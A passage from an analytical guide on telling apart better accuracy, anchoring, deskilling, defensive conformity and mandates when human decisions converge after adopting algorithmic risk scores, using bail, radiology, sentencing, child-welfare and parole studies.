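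The deciders and the tool may also use the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that a physician may not realize that an AI recommendation already takes key test results into account, and so may count them twice. If the accurate score's errors correlate at about 0.58 with each decider's case-level errors, total error is 9.25 instead of 6.25, but the variance of leans still falls to 1.

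The model's largest simplification is that it has no threshold for turning estimates into yes-or-no decisions. Moreno and Platt, with their thresholds of 40% and 25%, could both copy the score exactly and still disagree about every applicant who scores between those figures. Their estimates for an applicant at 5% risk could also converge without changing either decision. A fall in the variance of estimates from 4 to 1 therefore does not correspond to any fixed fall in the gap between approval rates.

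A fixed weight also doesn't account for people's ability to tell good advice from bad. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) instead relates accuracy on yes-or-no advice to how often people accept correct advice that contradicts them and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a decider is right 75% of the time alone, a tool is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they disagree on 35, and the tool is right in 20 of those. A decider who follows the tool in half of these disagreements at random will be right 77.5% of the time. One who overrides the tool just as often, but follows it in 16 of the 20 cases where it is right and in an average of 1.5 of the 15 where it is wrong, will be right 89.5% of the time.

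### What each cause predicts

Predictions about things other than the spread still follow from each cause. In the table below, "withheld scores" means deciders work without the tool for a while, and "repeal" means the office drops a rule limiting departures from the tool's scores. An asterisk marks a prediction that also follows from at least one other cause.

| | Outcomes | Overrides | Wrong scores | Withheld scores | Private opinions | Repeal of a rule |
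|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Better | Mostly correct | Deciders catch many of them | Old spread and old accuracy return* | Match what deciders file* | Little change* |
| Anchoring | Better or worse* | Too few when the score is wrong* | Deciders drift towards them | Old spread and old accuracy return* | Match what deciders file* | Little change* |
| Deskilling | Better or worse* | Too few when the score is wrong* | Deciders miss errors they once caught | Accuracy is below its old level | Match what deciders file* | Little change* |
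| Defensive conformity | Better or worse* | Too few when the score is wrong* | Deciders notice but go along* | Old spread and old accuracy return* | Differ from what deciders file* | Little change if the fear of blame remains* |
| Mandate | Better or worse* | Rare where the rule applies | Deciders notice but go along* | Old spread and old accuracy return* | Differ from what deciders file* | Old spread returns |

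If outcomes got worse, better accuracy could not be the whole explanation, but better outcomes are compatible with all five causes. Withholding the score can reveal deskilling but does little to distinguish the other four causes. Decision-makers' private opinions can show whether they believe what they file, but not whether that belief is justified.

Better accuracy and anchoring are especially hard to tell apart because decision-makers sincerely believe their answers in both cases. The best evidence is how they respond when the tool is wrong. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, chance-adjusted agreement between radiologists rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI. In 86 instances, most of the radiologists contradicted the tool, and they were right in 76 of them, which is consistent with better accuracy.

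Results are often less clear. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested doctors and medical students on images of eardrums, using invented AI advice that was correct for 18 images and wrong for three. With the advice, overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the gap in accuracy between the 18 images and the other three widened. Anchoring would widen the gap, but so would advice that helped with the 18 images and had no effect on the other three.

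The predictions also become harder to tell apart when causes combine. If caseworkers lose skill during years under a mandate, repealing it could bring back the old spread, along with larger errors than the office had before it bought the tool.

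## Testing for better accuracy with outcome data

To test for better accuracy, an analyst chooses the outcome that the decision is meant to affect, then compares error rates before and after adoption, at the same decision rate, to see whether errors fell along with variance. This is difficult, mainly because agencies learn the outcomes of only some of their cases and people disagree about what a decision is for.

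### Errors at the same decision rate

In the benefits office, the natural outcome is whether an applicant was really eligible. Suppose auditors check every approved application a year later. Suppose also that Moreno and Platt rank applicants by risk in exactly the same order, in both years, and differ only in how far down the list they keep approving. For every 100 applications that each of them receives, the audits might find this:

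| | Approved | Ineligible among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moreno, first year | 70 | 14 | 20% |
| Moreno, second year | 63 | 10 | 16% |
| Platt, first year | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| Platt, second year | 57 | 7 | 12% |

Neither Moreno nor Platt has changed in skill, though Moreno seems to have improved and Platt to have got worse. Moreno has stopped approving the seven applicants she was least sure about, four of whom were ineligible. Platt has started approving seven doubtful applicants he used to refuse.

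A fair test compares Moreno's errors in the second year with the errors she would have made in the first year if she had approved 63%. In this example, both figures are 10 in 63, so she shows no gain in skill. In a real office, the first-year figure might come from Moreno's own risk estimates, if she wrote them down, or from equally skilled colleagues who approved about 63% that year.

Holding the approval rate fixed also avoids an argument about which mistakes matter more. If Moreno approves the same number of people from a comparable caseload and one fewer of them is ineligible, she must have approved one more eligible person, so wrongful approvals and wrongful denials both fall.

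The office's combined figures can mislead an analyst even though its overall approval rate stayed at 60%. Ineligible approvals fell from 19 to 17 because the seven applicants Moreno dropped were riskier than the seven Platt added. Bringing equally skilled caseworkers to a common threshold does benefit the office, but a mandate could achieve that without either caseworker learning anything from the score. The analyst therefore needs to make the comparison for each caseworker as well as for the office.

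### Outcomes that the decision hides

The audits cover only approved applications, so nobody finds out how many of the people Platt refused were eligible. Selective outcomes, meaning outcomes that can be seen only for some cases because of the decision made, are common in decisions about risk. For example, a judge learns whether a defendant would commit misconduct before trial, such as missing a court date or being arrested again, only if the judge releases the defendant.

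If a judge's release rate stayed the same after adoption, the missing outcomes would matter little, because the analyst could compare misconduct among the people released in each period. But when variance between release rates falls, at least some judges' rates must have changed. The analyst then needs to know what would have happened if some cases had been decided differently.

The outcomes of released defendants are usually a poor substitute for the missing outcomes of detained defendants with similar scores, because judges see things that the score omits. If judges detain the low-score defendants who seem dangerous in person, the low-score defendants they release will make the whole low-score group look safer than it is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the same difficulty in measuring the accuracy and fairness of algorithms.

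Random assignment helps because the missing outcomes differ from judge to judge. Suppose several judges receive comparable groups of low-score defendants. Judges who release 80% of their group see misconduct in 10% of the people they release, and those who release 90% see it in 11%. If this linear trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 12%, which estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges detained. If one judge does release everyone, the analyst can observe that rate directly.

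### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses this approach to study bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city. The data cover 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. The court assigned these cases more or less at random to 62 judges working the same shifts. Each judge saw risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which the judge could override for any reason.

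The researchers calculated one number for each judge:

judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

Both rates count misconduct among released defendants. The first comes from court records. For the second, the researchers supposed that the algorithm released people in order from the lowest score until it matched the judge's release rate. Some of those people had been detained, so the researchers estimated the group's misconduct rate by extending the line across judges, as in the example above. They repeated this for a range of score cutoffs to cover the judges' different release rates.

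For instance, they estimated that the misconduct rate would be 13.8% if the court released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, just over 80% of defendants. A judge with that release rate and a misconduct rate of 16.2% would get a result of +2.4 points. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but releases more or fewer of them would get zero. A positive result means that a judge ranks defendants less accurately than the algorithm, and a negative result means that she ranks them more accurately.

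The average was an increase in misconduct of 2.4 points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. A judge's results in the first half of their cases helped predict their results in the second half, so the difference between judges was not all luck. The better judges seemed to make better use of information that the algorithm lacked, and they overrode it at least as often as the others did.

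The share of judges who beat the algorithm is uncertain. The estimate is 10 percent of 62 judges, or about six people, with a standard error of 6.1 percentage points. The researchers also caution that their estimates are generally too imprecise to show how well any particular judge performed.

Their most surprising claim, that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by releasing people at random, is even less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have done so if released, which implies a rate of only about 9% for those detained. It would be odd if judges had tended to detain the safer defendants. Because only 17% of defendants were detained, a standard error of 1 point on the 14.7% becomes about 6 points for that group, so the detained defendants may well have been as risky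 as the rest.

The study can't show whether the tool made these judges better or more alike, because the city had provided scores since the mid-2000s and the study covers no period without them. An analyst with records from before and after adoption could use this method to interpret a fall in variance. They would compute the same score for both sets of cases and calculate each judge's difference from the algorithm in each period. The algorithm would be a fixed standard for comparing the two periods, even if release rates had changed.

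Suppose that before adoption, nine judges have misconduct rates among their defendants 3 points higher than the algorithm would produce, and a tenth has a rate 3 points lower. The average is then 2.4 points higher than the algorithm's. If all ten start copying the algorithm's ranking, these differences fall to zero. Average misconduct falls by 2.4 points, and most defendants get more accurate decisions. But misconduct among the tenth judge's defendants rises by 3 points, because she no longer uses information that the algorithm never had.

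Average accuracy alone can make copying look like learning, so it is worth checking separately the people who did best before the tool arrived. Copying a tool can make a judge as accurate as the tool, but no more accurate. If judges who used to do worse than the algorithm now beat it at the same release rate, they must be adding something of their own.

### What the comparison assumes

The method assumes that the line across judges continues in roughly the same direction beyond the cases they released. Angelova and colleagues had many lenient judges, so they usually didn't have to extend it far. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining cases, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without random assignment, the same best-case and worst-case assumptions were consistent with any share from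 0% to 98%.

The other main assumption is that judges have a single legitimate objective and that the analyst has measured it. In this city, the law directed bail judges to release most people while minimizing pretrial misconduct, and to consider other facts only if they were relevant to that risk. If judges were also allowed to weigh a defendant's job or children, a higher misconduct rate might reflect a different aim rather than worse prediction.

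Judges with the same legal objective can still disagree, since some may worry far more about violence than about missed court dates. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct separately and with a measure of the misconduct's social cost. The results were similar, and 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm on the social cost measure. The researchers note that sentencing is different, because judges may lawfully pursue several aims at once in setting a sentence.

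### Separating skill from thresholds

Researchers can also measure decision-makers against one another rather than against an algorithm. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019) did this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, using radiologists who read chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. Their final sample had about 4.7 million cases and 3,199 radiologists, and it involved no AI tool.

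Outcomes are selectively observed here too, but in the opposite direction. Once a patient has received antibiotics for pneumonia, it is often impossible to tell whether the diagnosis was right. If the radiologist misses a case, the illness should soon become obvious. The researchers counted a miss when a patient who had left without a pneumonia diagnosis received one within ten days.

They then compared each radiologist's diagnosis rate with their miss rate, both as shares of all their patients. If two equally skilled radiologists see comparable patients, the one who diagnoses more should miss fewer, or at least no more. *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary by the same researchers in Microeconomic Insights, uses this to rank pairs of radiologists. One who both diagnoses more patients and misses more is the less skilled of the two. So is one who diagnoses ten fewer patients but misses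 fifteen more, because a stricter threshold that removes ten diagnoses can add at most ten misses.

The radiologists who diagnosed the most pneumonia also tended to miss the most cases, so radiologists can't all have been equally skilled. To estimate how much skill mattered, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which some radiologists receive more accurate signals of a patient's condition than others, and each weighs missed cases against false alarms. They estimated that radiologists, on average, treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone with those priorities should diagnose pneumonia whenever its probability exceeds about 13%, or 1/(1 + 6.71).

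In the model, giving everyone the same skill reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same view of how bad each kind of error is reduced variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on miss rates. The figures for diagnosis rates need not add up to 100% because the two factors interact. These results suggest that differences in skill explain a large part of the variation that looks like differences in caution.

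### Why equal rates can make things worse

A radiologist who is bad at telling sick patients from healthy ones has good reason to diagnose more patients. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia. Both consider a miss seven times as bad as a false alarm, so they diagnose pneumonia in anyone whose risk appears to be above 12.5%.

The skilled radiologist finds 60 suspicious X-rays, and 48 of those patients are ill. The less skilled one finds 60 that look very suspicious, and 30 of those patients are ill. He finds another 60 that look mildly suspicious, and 12 of those patients are ill. Their risk is 20%, so he diagnoses the second group as well. The hospital then tells him to diagnose only 60 patients, to make its radiologists more consistent.

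| | Diagnoses | False alarms | Misses | Cost (false alarms + 7 × misses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled radiologist | 60 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Less skilled, free to choose | 120 | 78 | 8 | 134 |
| Less skilled, limited to 60 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 170 |

The difference in diagnosis rates has disappeared, but misses have risen from 8 to 20 and the total cost by more than a quarter. The two radiologists had the same 12.5% threshold all along. The limit forces the less skilled one to ignore patients he rightly believes are at risk.

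Suppose the hospital had instead given him an AI tool that made him as good as his colleague. He would still have gone from 120 diagnoses to 60, but his misses would have fallen from 8 to 2. We can distinguish the two cases by counting misses, but not by comparing diagnosis rates. In a real department, the most useful thing to check is probably whether the people who diagnosed the most miss fewer or more patients as their rates fall towards those of their colleagues.

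Chan and colleagues simulated a single cutoff for all radiologists, which in their model amounts to giving everyone the same diagnosis rate. Even the best such cutoff made outcomes worse overall, because it reduced false alarms but added missed cases. Allowing cutoffs to vary with skill helped only a little. Raising the skill of the bottom quarter of radiologists to the 25th percentile helped much more.

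These results come from a model, and they depend on society weighing diagnostic errors much as the radiologists do. If society cared far less about missed cases than radiologists do, making cutoffs uniform could do more good than improving skill.

### When judges have other aims

The same-rate comparison is much harder to use when a decision has several legitimate purposes. In 2002, Virginia's courts introduced a risk score statewide for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft or fraud offences. Defendants with low scores received a recommendation for diversion, which meant a shorter jail or prison term or none at all. The score was meant to predict whether someone would commit another felony, and youth counted heavily against a defendant.

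Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges often declined to treat youth this way. Among defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines, those under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to receive diversion. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. In a simulation where judges fully followed the recommendations, it rose by 15 points.

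Stevenson and Doleac conclude from the pattern of sentences that judges were knowingly lenient with young offenders, in line with a long tradition of treating them as less culpable. Judges who underestimated how often young people reoffend would produce the same pattern, but deliberate leniency seems more likely because the tradition is so well established. Most of these cases ended in guilty pleas, so prosecutors probably contributed to the leniency too. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) are a little more cautious and call the departures "suggestive of alternative objectives".

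An analyst who counted only new convictions would treat every lenient sentence for a high-risk 20-year-old as an error. If a tool later led judges to stop making these exceptions, their sentences might become more alike and reoffending might fall, and the analyst would conclude that accuracy had improved. But whether sentencing had improved would depend on how much weight the law gives to youth, which conviction records don't show.

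Analysts should not assume that every departure from a score serves a legitimate aim. Among Virginia defendants who were not recommended for diversion, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. The analyst should write down the permitted aims before looking at the results, then test for accuracy within groups that the law allows judges to treat differently. For example, comparing 20-year-olds only with other 20-year-olds prevents general leniency towards young people from being counted as poor prediction.

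Stevenson and Doleac expect that reluctance to jail young people also influences bail decisions, even where prevention is the only official purpose, and that earlier research therefore exaggerated judges' prediction errors. Angelova and colleagues answer this fairly well for the city in their bail study. They repeated their comparison of judges with the algorithm within groups defined by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. General leniency towards the young can't explain that, though judges might still have had other aims that varied within each group.

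Virginia's experience also shows that a tool can change decisions without clearly improving outcomes. Sentences became harsher for people with high scores and lighter for people with low ones, yet Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This may be partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants and partly because reoffending is hard to predict. Differences in the risk score explained less than 2% of the variation in new convictions among defendants who were not incarcerated. Judges also seem to have been less influenced by the score after the first two years.

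### When the outcome is another person's decision

Many recorded outcomes depend partly on human decisions. A new arrest depends on the police as well as the defendant, so a judge may look less accurate for releasing people who live in heavily policed areas. In the radiology study, a missed pneumonia entered the data only if the patient returned to a veterans' facility and another clinician recognized it. The results held up when Chan and colleagues looked only at patients who relied heavily on these facilities, and when they counted only misses serious enough for a hospital admission.

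The problem is worse if the people who produce the outcome also see the tool's score. Suppose the benefits office's auditors check applications with high scores most closely. They will find more ineligible people there, and caseworkers who follow the score will seem to be getting more accurate. To avoid this, an office can have auditors check a random sample of applications without seeing the scores, or use records from an organization that has no access to the tool.

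*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a child-protection tool in Colorado that used outside records of this kind. Teams of about five social workers in one county decided which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal to foster care within two years. Removal is itself a decision by the agency and the people who work with it, so it would have been a poor test of whether children were safer. The researchers instead used statewide hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

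The trial included 4,681 children named in 2,832 referrals. A lottery decided for each household whether the team could see the score. Among children whose teams had access, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower, at about 13 per 100 children, compared with 17 per 100 among the others. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), so this result on its own is only suggestive. A broader index of harm combining six types of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046).

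The overall share of families investigated did not change, so the trial comes close to a same-rate comparison. Teams seem to have reduced harm by choosing different families to investigate. Investigations of high-scoring children did not increase, so teams did not simply follow the score. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool drew attention to things it didn't measure, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills think that workers may have considered which children an investigation would help, who may not be the children at the highest risk.

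This is good evidence that a tool can improve decisions even when workers don't follow it mechanically. It is not evidence about variance between workers or teams, because the trial was designed only to compare households whose scores the teams could see with households whose scores they could not. Measuring that variance would have been difficult, since team membership changed non-randomly from day to day and each team had to reach a unanimous decision. A trial could measure the tool's effects on both outcomes and variance in the same cases if it randomly assigned referrals to teams and separately randomized which scores the teams saw.

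## Reading override patterns

Outcomes can take years to arrive, but an agency can record overrides from the first day it uses a tool. The pattern of overrides can help show whether deciders became more alike because they learned from the tool's advice or because they stopped questioning it. For every case, the agency should keep:

- the score and recommendation, exactly as the decider saw them
- any decision the decider made before seeing them
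- the final decision
- the reason for any override
- the name of anyone who approved or rejected the override
- the later outcome.

The override log should also include attempts that a supervisor rejected. In these cases the final decision matches the recommendation, so without a record of the attempt, the decider will appear to have agreed with the tool.

An override rate is little evidence on its own, because a low rate is consistent with both an accurate tool and passive acceptance of a poor one. Suppose the tool in Moreno and Platt's office gives wrong advice on 5 files in every 100. A caseworker who catches every mistake and accepts everything else will override 5% of recommendations, but so will one who overrides five arbitrarily picked files and accepts the rest unread. If the tool is instead wrong on 30 files in every 100, a 5% override rate means that at least 25 of those mistakes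 get through.

### Where overrides occur and who makes them

An analyst can start by plotting the override rate against the score. Suppose the benefits tool advises refusal at a 30% risk of ineligibility. If Platt refuses everyone above 25% and approves everyone else, he has a stricter threshold, and the score alone predicts his overrides. If he overrides the advice for some applicants at 28% but not others, and for a few at 40% as well, something besides the score must be affecting his decisions, which could be a fact in the file or his mood.

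Overrides may also follow some other feature of the case, such as the charge. In New York City, a tool that estimates whether people will return to court recommended release without bail for 79% of those charged with violent felonies between 2021 and 2023. Judges granted it to 25%, according to the Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025). For misdemeanours, the figures were 92% and 78%. Judges must have departed from the tool in at least 54% of the violent felony cases, but could have done so in as few as 14% of the misdemeanour cases. They seem to have been acting on a widely held view about serious charges more than correcting the tool's mistakes in individual cases.

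The next step is to check whether a few people make most of the overrides. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a report from the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that 15% of judges followed their tool's recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's age, previous occupation and area helped predict how often they followed these recommendations, but the characteristics the researchers observed left half of the variation between judges unexplained.

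The judges who followed the tool most released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, yet reoffending was no different among the defendants assigned to the two groups. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the judges who often overrode the tool could release more people without harming public safety. If the groups' caseloads were comparable, those judges' extra detentions prevented little crime.

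Some clustering of overrides will occur by chance. If every decision-maker has a true override rate of 8% and handles 100 cases, totals of 3 to 13 overrides will be common.

### Whether overrides agree and whether they help

The office can test whether different deciders would override the same cases by giving a second person a sample of overridden files, with the recommendation shown and the first decision hidden. If the original overrides were whims, the second person will override these files no more often than any others. If they were based on something in the files, the second person will often make the same overrides. Agreement doesn't show that the overrides were right, though, because both people may share a prejudice.

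The analyst needs outcome data to tell whether overrides improve decisions. When a yes-or-no decision has a right answer, each override either corrects a mistake or makes one. A high override rate is not necessarily a bad sign, since the bail judges who outperformed their algorithm overrode it at least as often as their colleagues did.

Outcomes are harder to interpret when the decision can change them. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers in Georgia, who decide how closely to supervise people after prison. A tool scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision. Among 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a boundary between levels, officers overrode the recommendation to choose stricter supervision for 1,254 and looser supervision for 941.

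The rate of new arrests within three years was 5 to 8 percentage points lower after stricter overrides than when officers followed the tool, depending on what else the researchers adjusted for. Looser overrides made no clear difference. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit of stricter overrides is probably larger, because officers chose people they considered more dangerous. But the estimate could easily be too high. The people they chose had more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer arrests for drugs, property crime and felonies overall, so they may have been less likely to face a new arrest whatever the officer did.

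Randomly assigning parolees to officers doesn't solve this problem, because each officer still chooses whom to override. A safer method would be to compare all the parolees of officers who often impose stricter supervision with all the parolees of officers who rarely do.

*Risk Assessment Overrides*, an article on the same kind of discretion, has a much less favourable subtitle, "Shuffling the Risk Deck Without Any Improvements in Prediction". The two conclusions are compatible, because extra supervision might prevent some crimes even if officers are no better than the tool at predicting who will commit them.

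### Two offices with the same rate

Two hypothetical benefits offices illustrate how these checks work together. Each has ten caseworkers who decide 100 files apiece, and the tool recommends refusal when the risk of ineligibility is 30% or higher. Staff in each office override 8% of recommendations, or 80 of 1,000. Auditors later determine the correct decision for every overridden file.

| | North office | South office |
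|---|---|---|
| Where overrides occur | On both sides of the 30% cutoff, and only on some of the files with any given score | Nearly all are refusals of applicants scoring 20% to 30% |
| Who makes them | Each caseworker makes between 5 and 11 | Two caseworkers make 35 each, and the other eight make 10 between them |
| Second caseworker makes the same override | 30 of 50 files | 6 of 50 files |
| Overrides that were right | 56 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

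The North office's caseworkers seem to notice the same things in the files, and their overrides are usually right. These overrides corrected 56 mistakes and introduced 24, so the office made 32 more correct decisions than if it had followed every recommendation. The South office's overrides come mostly from two people with a stricter threshold, and the office made 40 fewer correct decisions than if it had followed the tool.

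If variance had fallen in the North office, better accuracy would be a plausible explanation. In the South office, eight people accept nearly everything the tool recommends, so their approval rates would be close together whether or not they read the files. To find out how much they miss, auditors would also need to check a random sample of accepted recommendations.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

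Researchers can rarely tell which of a tool's scores were wrong when people used them, but a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made this possible. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 and flags those with the highest estimated risk that a child will enter foster care. Workers need a supervisor's approval to leave a flagged report uninvestigated.

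The county later discovered that the software had been reading some records as zeros, so it had often displayed scores that were too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed scores with corrected ones. Nobody has been able to reproduce the fault since, so an office that saved only recalculated scores could not recover the displayed ones to make this comparison.

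Workers clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its arrival, but chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a flag according to the corrected scores, up from 58% before the tool arrived.

Workers also used some judgment in following the displayed score. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the rest. They overrode 34% of all the software's flags by not investigating the report, and 43% of the mistaken ones.

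However, the fault did not affect reports at random, so the reports with wrong scores may have differed from the others in ways that workers could see. In a second paper, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova examined this with regressions on 23,626 reports, comparing reports with the same corrected score and adjusting for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Workers' odds of investigating reports with scores that were too low were about 1.7 times as high as for reports with correct scores. If workers had simply followed the displayed scores, they would have investigated the reports with low scores less often than those with correct scores.

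These families seem to have been at higher risk than even the corrected scores suggested. Once workers had investigated, the odds that the county offered the family services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high. Both are decisions by county staff and not direct measures of harm, but they suggest that the hotline workers had found real reasons for concern. The comparison does not rule out that the score influenced the workers, who might have investigated even more of these families if the display had been correct.

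There is much less evidence that workers could resist false alarms. Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 mistakenly flagged cases. If the earlier figure of 57% is based on a similar number, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points, and the difference from 66% could be chance. In the later analysis, workers seemed more likely to investigate a mistakenly flagged report than a similar one without a flag, and these investigations led to services less often. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged workers from overriding the flag.

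Hotline workers could still look up the original records, which were correct, and many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. Both probably helped them notice scores that were too low.

### Newer workers and turnover

Newer workers lacked that practice. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, studied 28,736 reports that 76 workers handled at the same hotline between December 2016 and December 2019. They compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool arrived, with 16 junior workers, who started afterwards. The other 49 were mostly temporary staff.

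For otherwise similar reports, each extra point on the displayed score raised the chance of an investigation by about 0.8 percentage points with a senior worker and 1.1 with a junior one. Between a score of 1 and a score of 20, the chance rose by about 15 percentage points for senior workers and 21 for junior workers. Junior workers investigated fewer reports than senior workers, by nearly 10 percentage points at a score of 1 and about 4 at a score of 20.

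People who learned the job with the tool may rely on it more, but experience may not fully explain the difference, because temporary staff followed the score about as loosely as senior workers did. Supervisors also said they sometimes gave complex cases to more experienced workers. The groups' caseloads had similar average scores, but scores may not reflect that complexity.

Closer tracking did not make junior workers noticeably worse at dealing with wrong scores. When the displayed score was too low and the report had no flag, all three groups were about 14 or 15 percentage points more likely to investigate than when the score was correct. Cheng and Chouldechova found no significant difference among the groups, but they did not measure whether any of the groups made better decisions overall.

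The study suggests how staff turnover alone could lower the variance between deciders. In the earlier model, each decider files a weighted average of their own estimate and the score. Suppose experienced workers give the score a weight of 0.2, newcomers give it 0.6, and personal leans have a variance of 4 in both groups. The variance due to leans in the filed estimates is then 2.56 among experienced workers and 0.64 among newcomers. Once newcomers have replaced all the experienced workers, this variance has fallen by three-quarters, although no individual has changed how they decide.

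Those weights differ much more than the Allegheny results suggest, so the effect there would probably be smaller. Variance might rise at first, because junior workers investigated fewer reports than their senior colleagues. An analyst who follows only long-serving staff, as TRAC did with immigration judges, can see whether individuals changed. If they did not, the tool may still have contributed to the fall in variance, since newcomers might have developed more varied habits without a score to learn from.

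### Agreement that owes nothing to the tool

A final decision that matches the recommendation does not show that the decider followed the tool, because they may have reached the same answer without it. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) observed this in Douglas County, Colorado, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They analysed transcripts of meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. For some reports, chosen at random, the team could look at a risk score from 1 to 20 after discussing the report and reaching an initial decision.

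If the score fitted the decision, the team acknowledged this and moved on to the next report. Caseworkers mostly disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and one called a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score conflicted with their judgment, they usually explained it away by saying the tool put too much weight on a family's history or did not account for its present circumstances. Only two decisions changed because of a score. In both, the team had decided against an investigation and reconsidered after seeing a high score, 16 in one case and 20 in the other.

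These teams were new to the tool and had little training in how it worked, so Eiermann and colleagues caution that people with more exposure to such scores might respond differently. But in a workplace like this one, a high rate of agreement would be weak evidence of the tool's influence.

Recording people's decisions before they see the tool's recommendations makes its influence measurable. Suppose Moreno and Platt each write down a decision on 100 files and then see the recommendations. Moreno disagrees with 6 and changes her mind about 1. Platt disagrees with 35 and changes his mind about 30. Both have an override rate of 5%, but Moreno changes her mind in one-sixth of her disagreements and Platt in six-sevenths of his. Whether Platt is right to change his mind depends on how often the tool is right in those 30 cases.

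Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation can make them follow it less closely. An office that normally shows the recommendation at the start could collect these first decisions for a random sample of files, then check whether final decisions in the sample differ from those on the other files.

### Overrides that the record misses

Staff can also get around a recommendation without overriding it. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across the United States, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there enter facts about a defendant into a risk tool, which produces a recommendation for the judge. One officer described going back to borderline cases and changing the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. If it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answers.

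The record would then show that the officer agreed with the tool. If the office keeps every version of the inputs, an analyst can look for late changes that reverse a recommendation. The analyst can also check whether unusually many cases fall just on one side of the cutoff. Differences in inputs aren't always deliberate, however. Two officers at the same Virginia agency told Riley different rules for counting a defendant as employed, one requiring 20 hours of work a week and the other 30.

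Other overrides appear in comments to the court rather than in the override rate. Under Virginia's guidelines, officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. They can stay within this limit by leaving a recommendation unchanged and describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court. In another jurisdiction, which had no formal override policy, pretrial staff added their own narratives to the documents judges received. If the override rate falls after an agency introduces a limit, the analyst should check whether these written comments have become longer or more frequent.

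The reasons staff record for overrides may also be incomplete. Some officers told Riley that they opposed release for people charged with rape or child sexual abuse partly because they feared blame if the person reoffended. Such an override shows that the officer resisted the tool, but not that they thought the defendant was more dangerous than the tool's assessment indicated.

Some cases never receive a recommendation. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial officers at one agency suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined to take part. The override rate excludes these cases because there is no recommendation to override. The analyst should count them separately and check whether their share changed while variance fell.

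## Changing or withholding the AI's advice to detect anchoring and deskilling

To detect anchoring or deskilling, an analyst needs to know what caseworkers would have decided with a different score or with none. An override log cannot show this, because it records only how they responded to the scores they saw. An office can find out by randomly showing different scores for comparable files, by studying files where the score was wrong, or by hiding the score on a random share of files.

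Suppose three benefits offices buy the same tool, which gives wrong advice on 20 files in every 100. In each office, the gap between caseworkers' approval rates shrinks by the same amount, and correct decisions rise from 75 to 82 per 100 files. A year later, each office hides the tool's advice on a random sample of files, and auditors determine the correct decisions.

| Correct decisions | Before the tool (100 files) | With the tool (100 files) | Tool right (80 files) | Tool wrong (20 files) | Score hidden a year later (100 files) |
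|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 75 | 82 | 76 | 6 | 75 |
| Learning | 75 | 82 | 69 | 13 | 80 |
| Deskilling | 75 | 82 | 77 | 5 | 68 |

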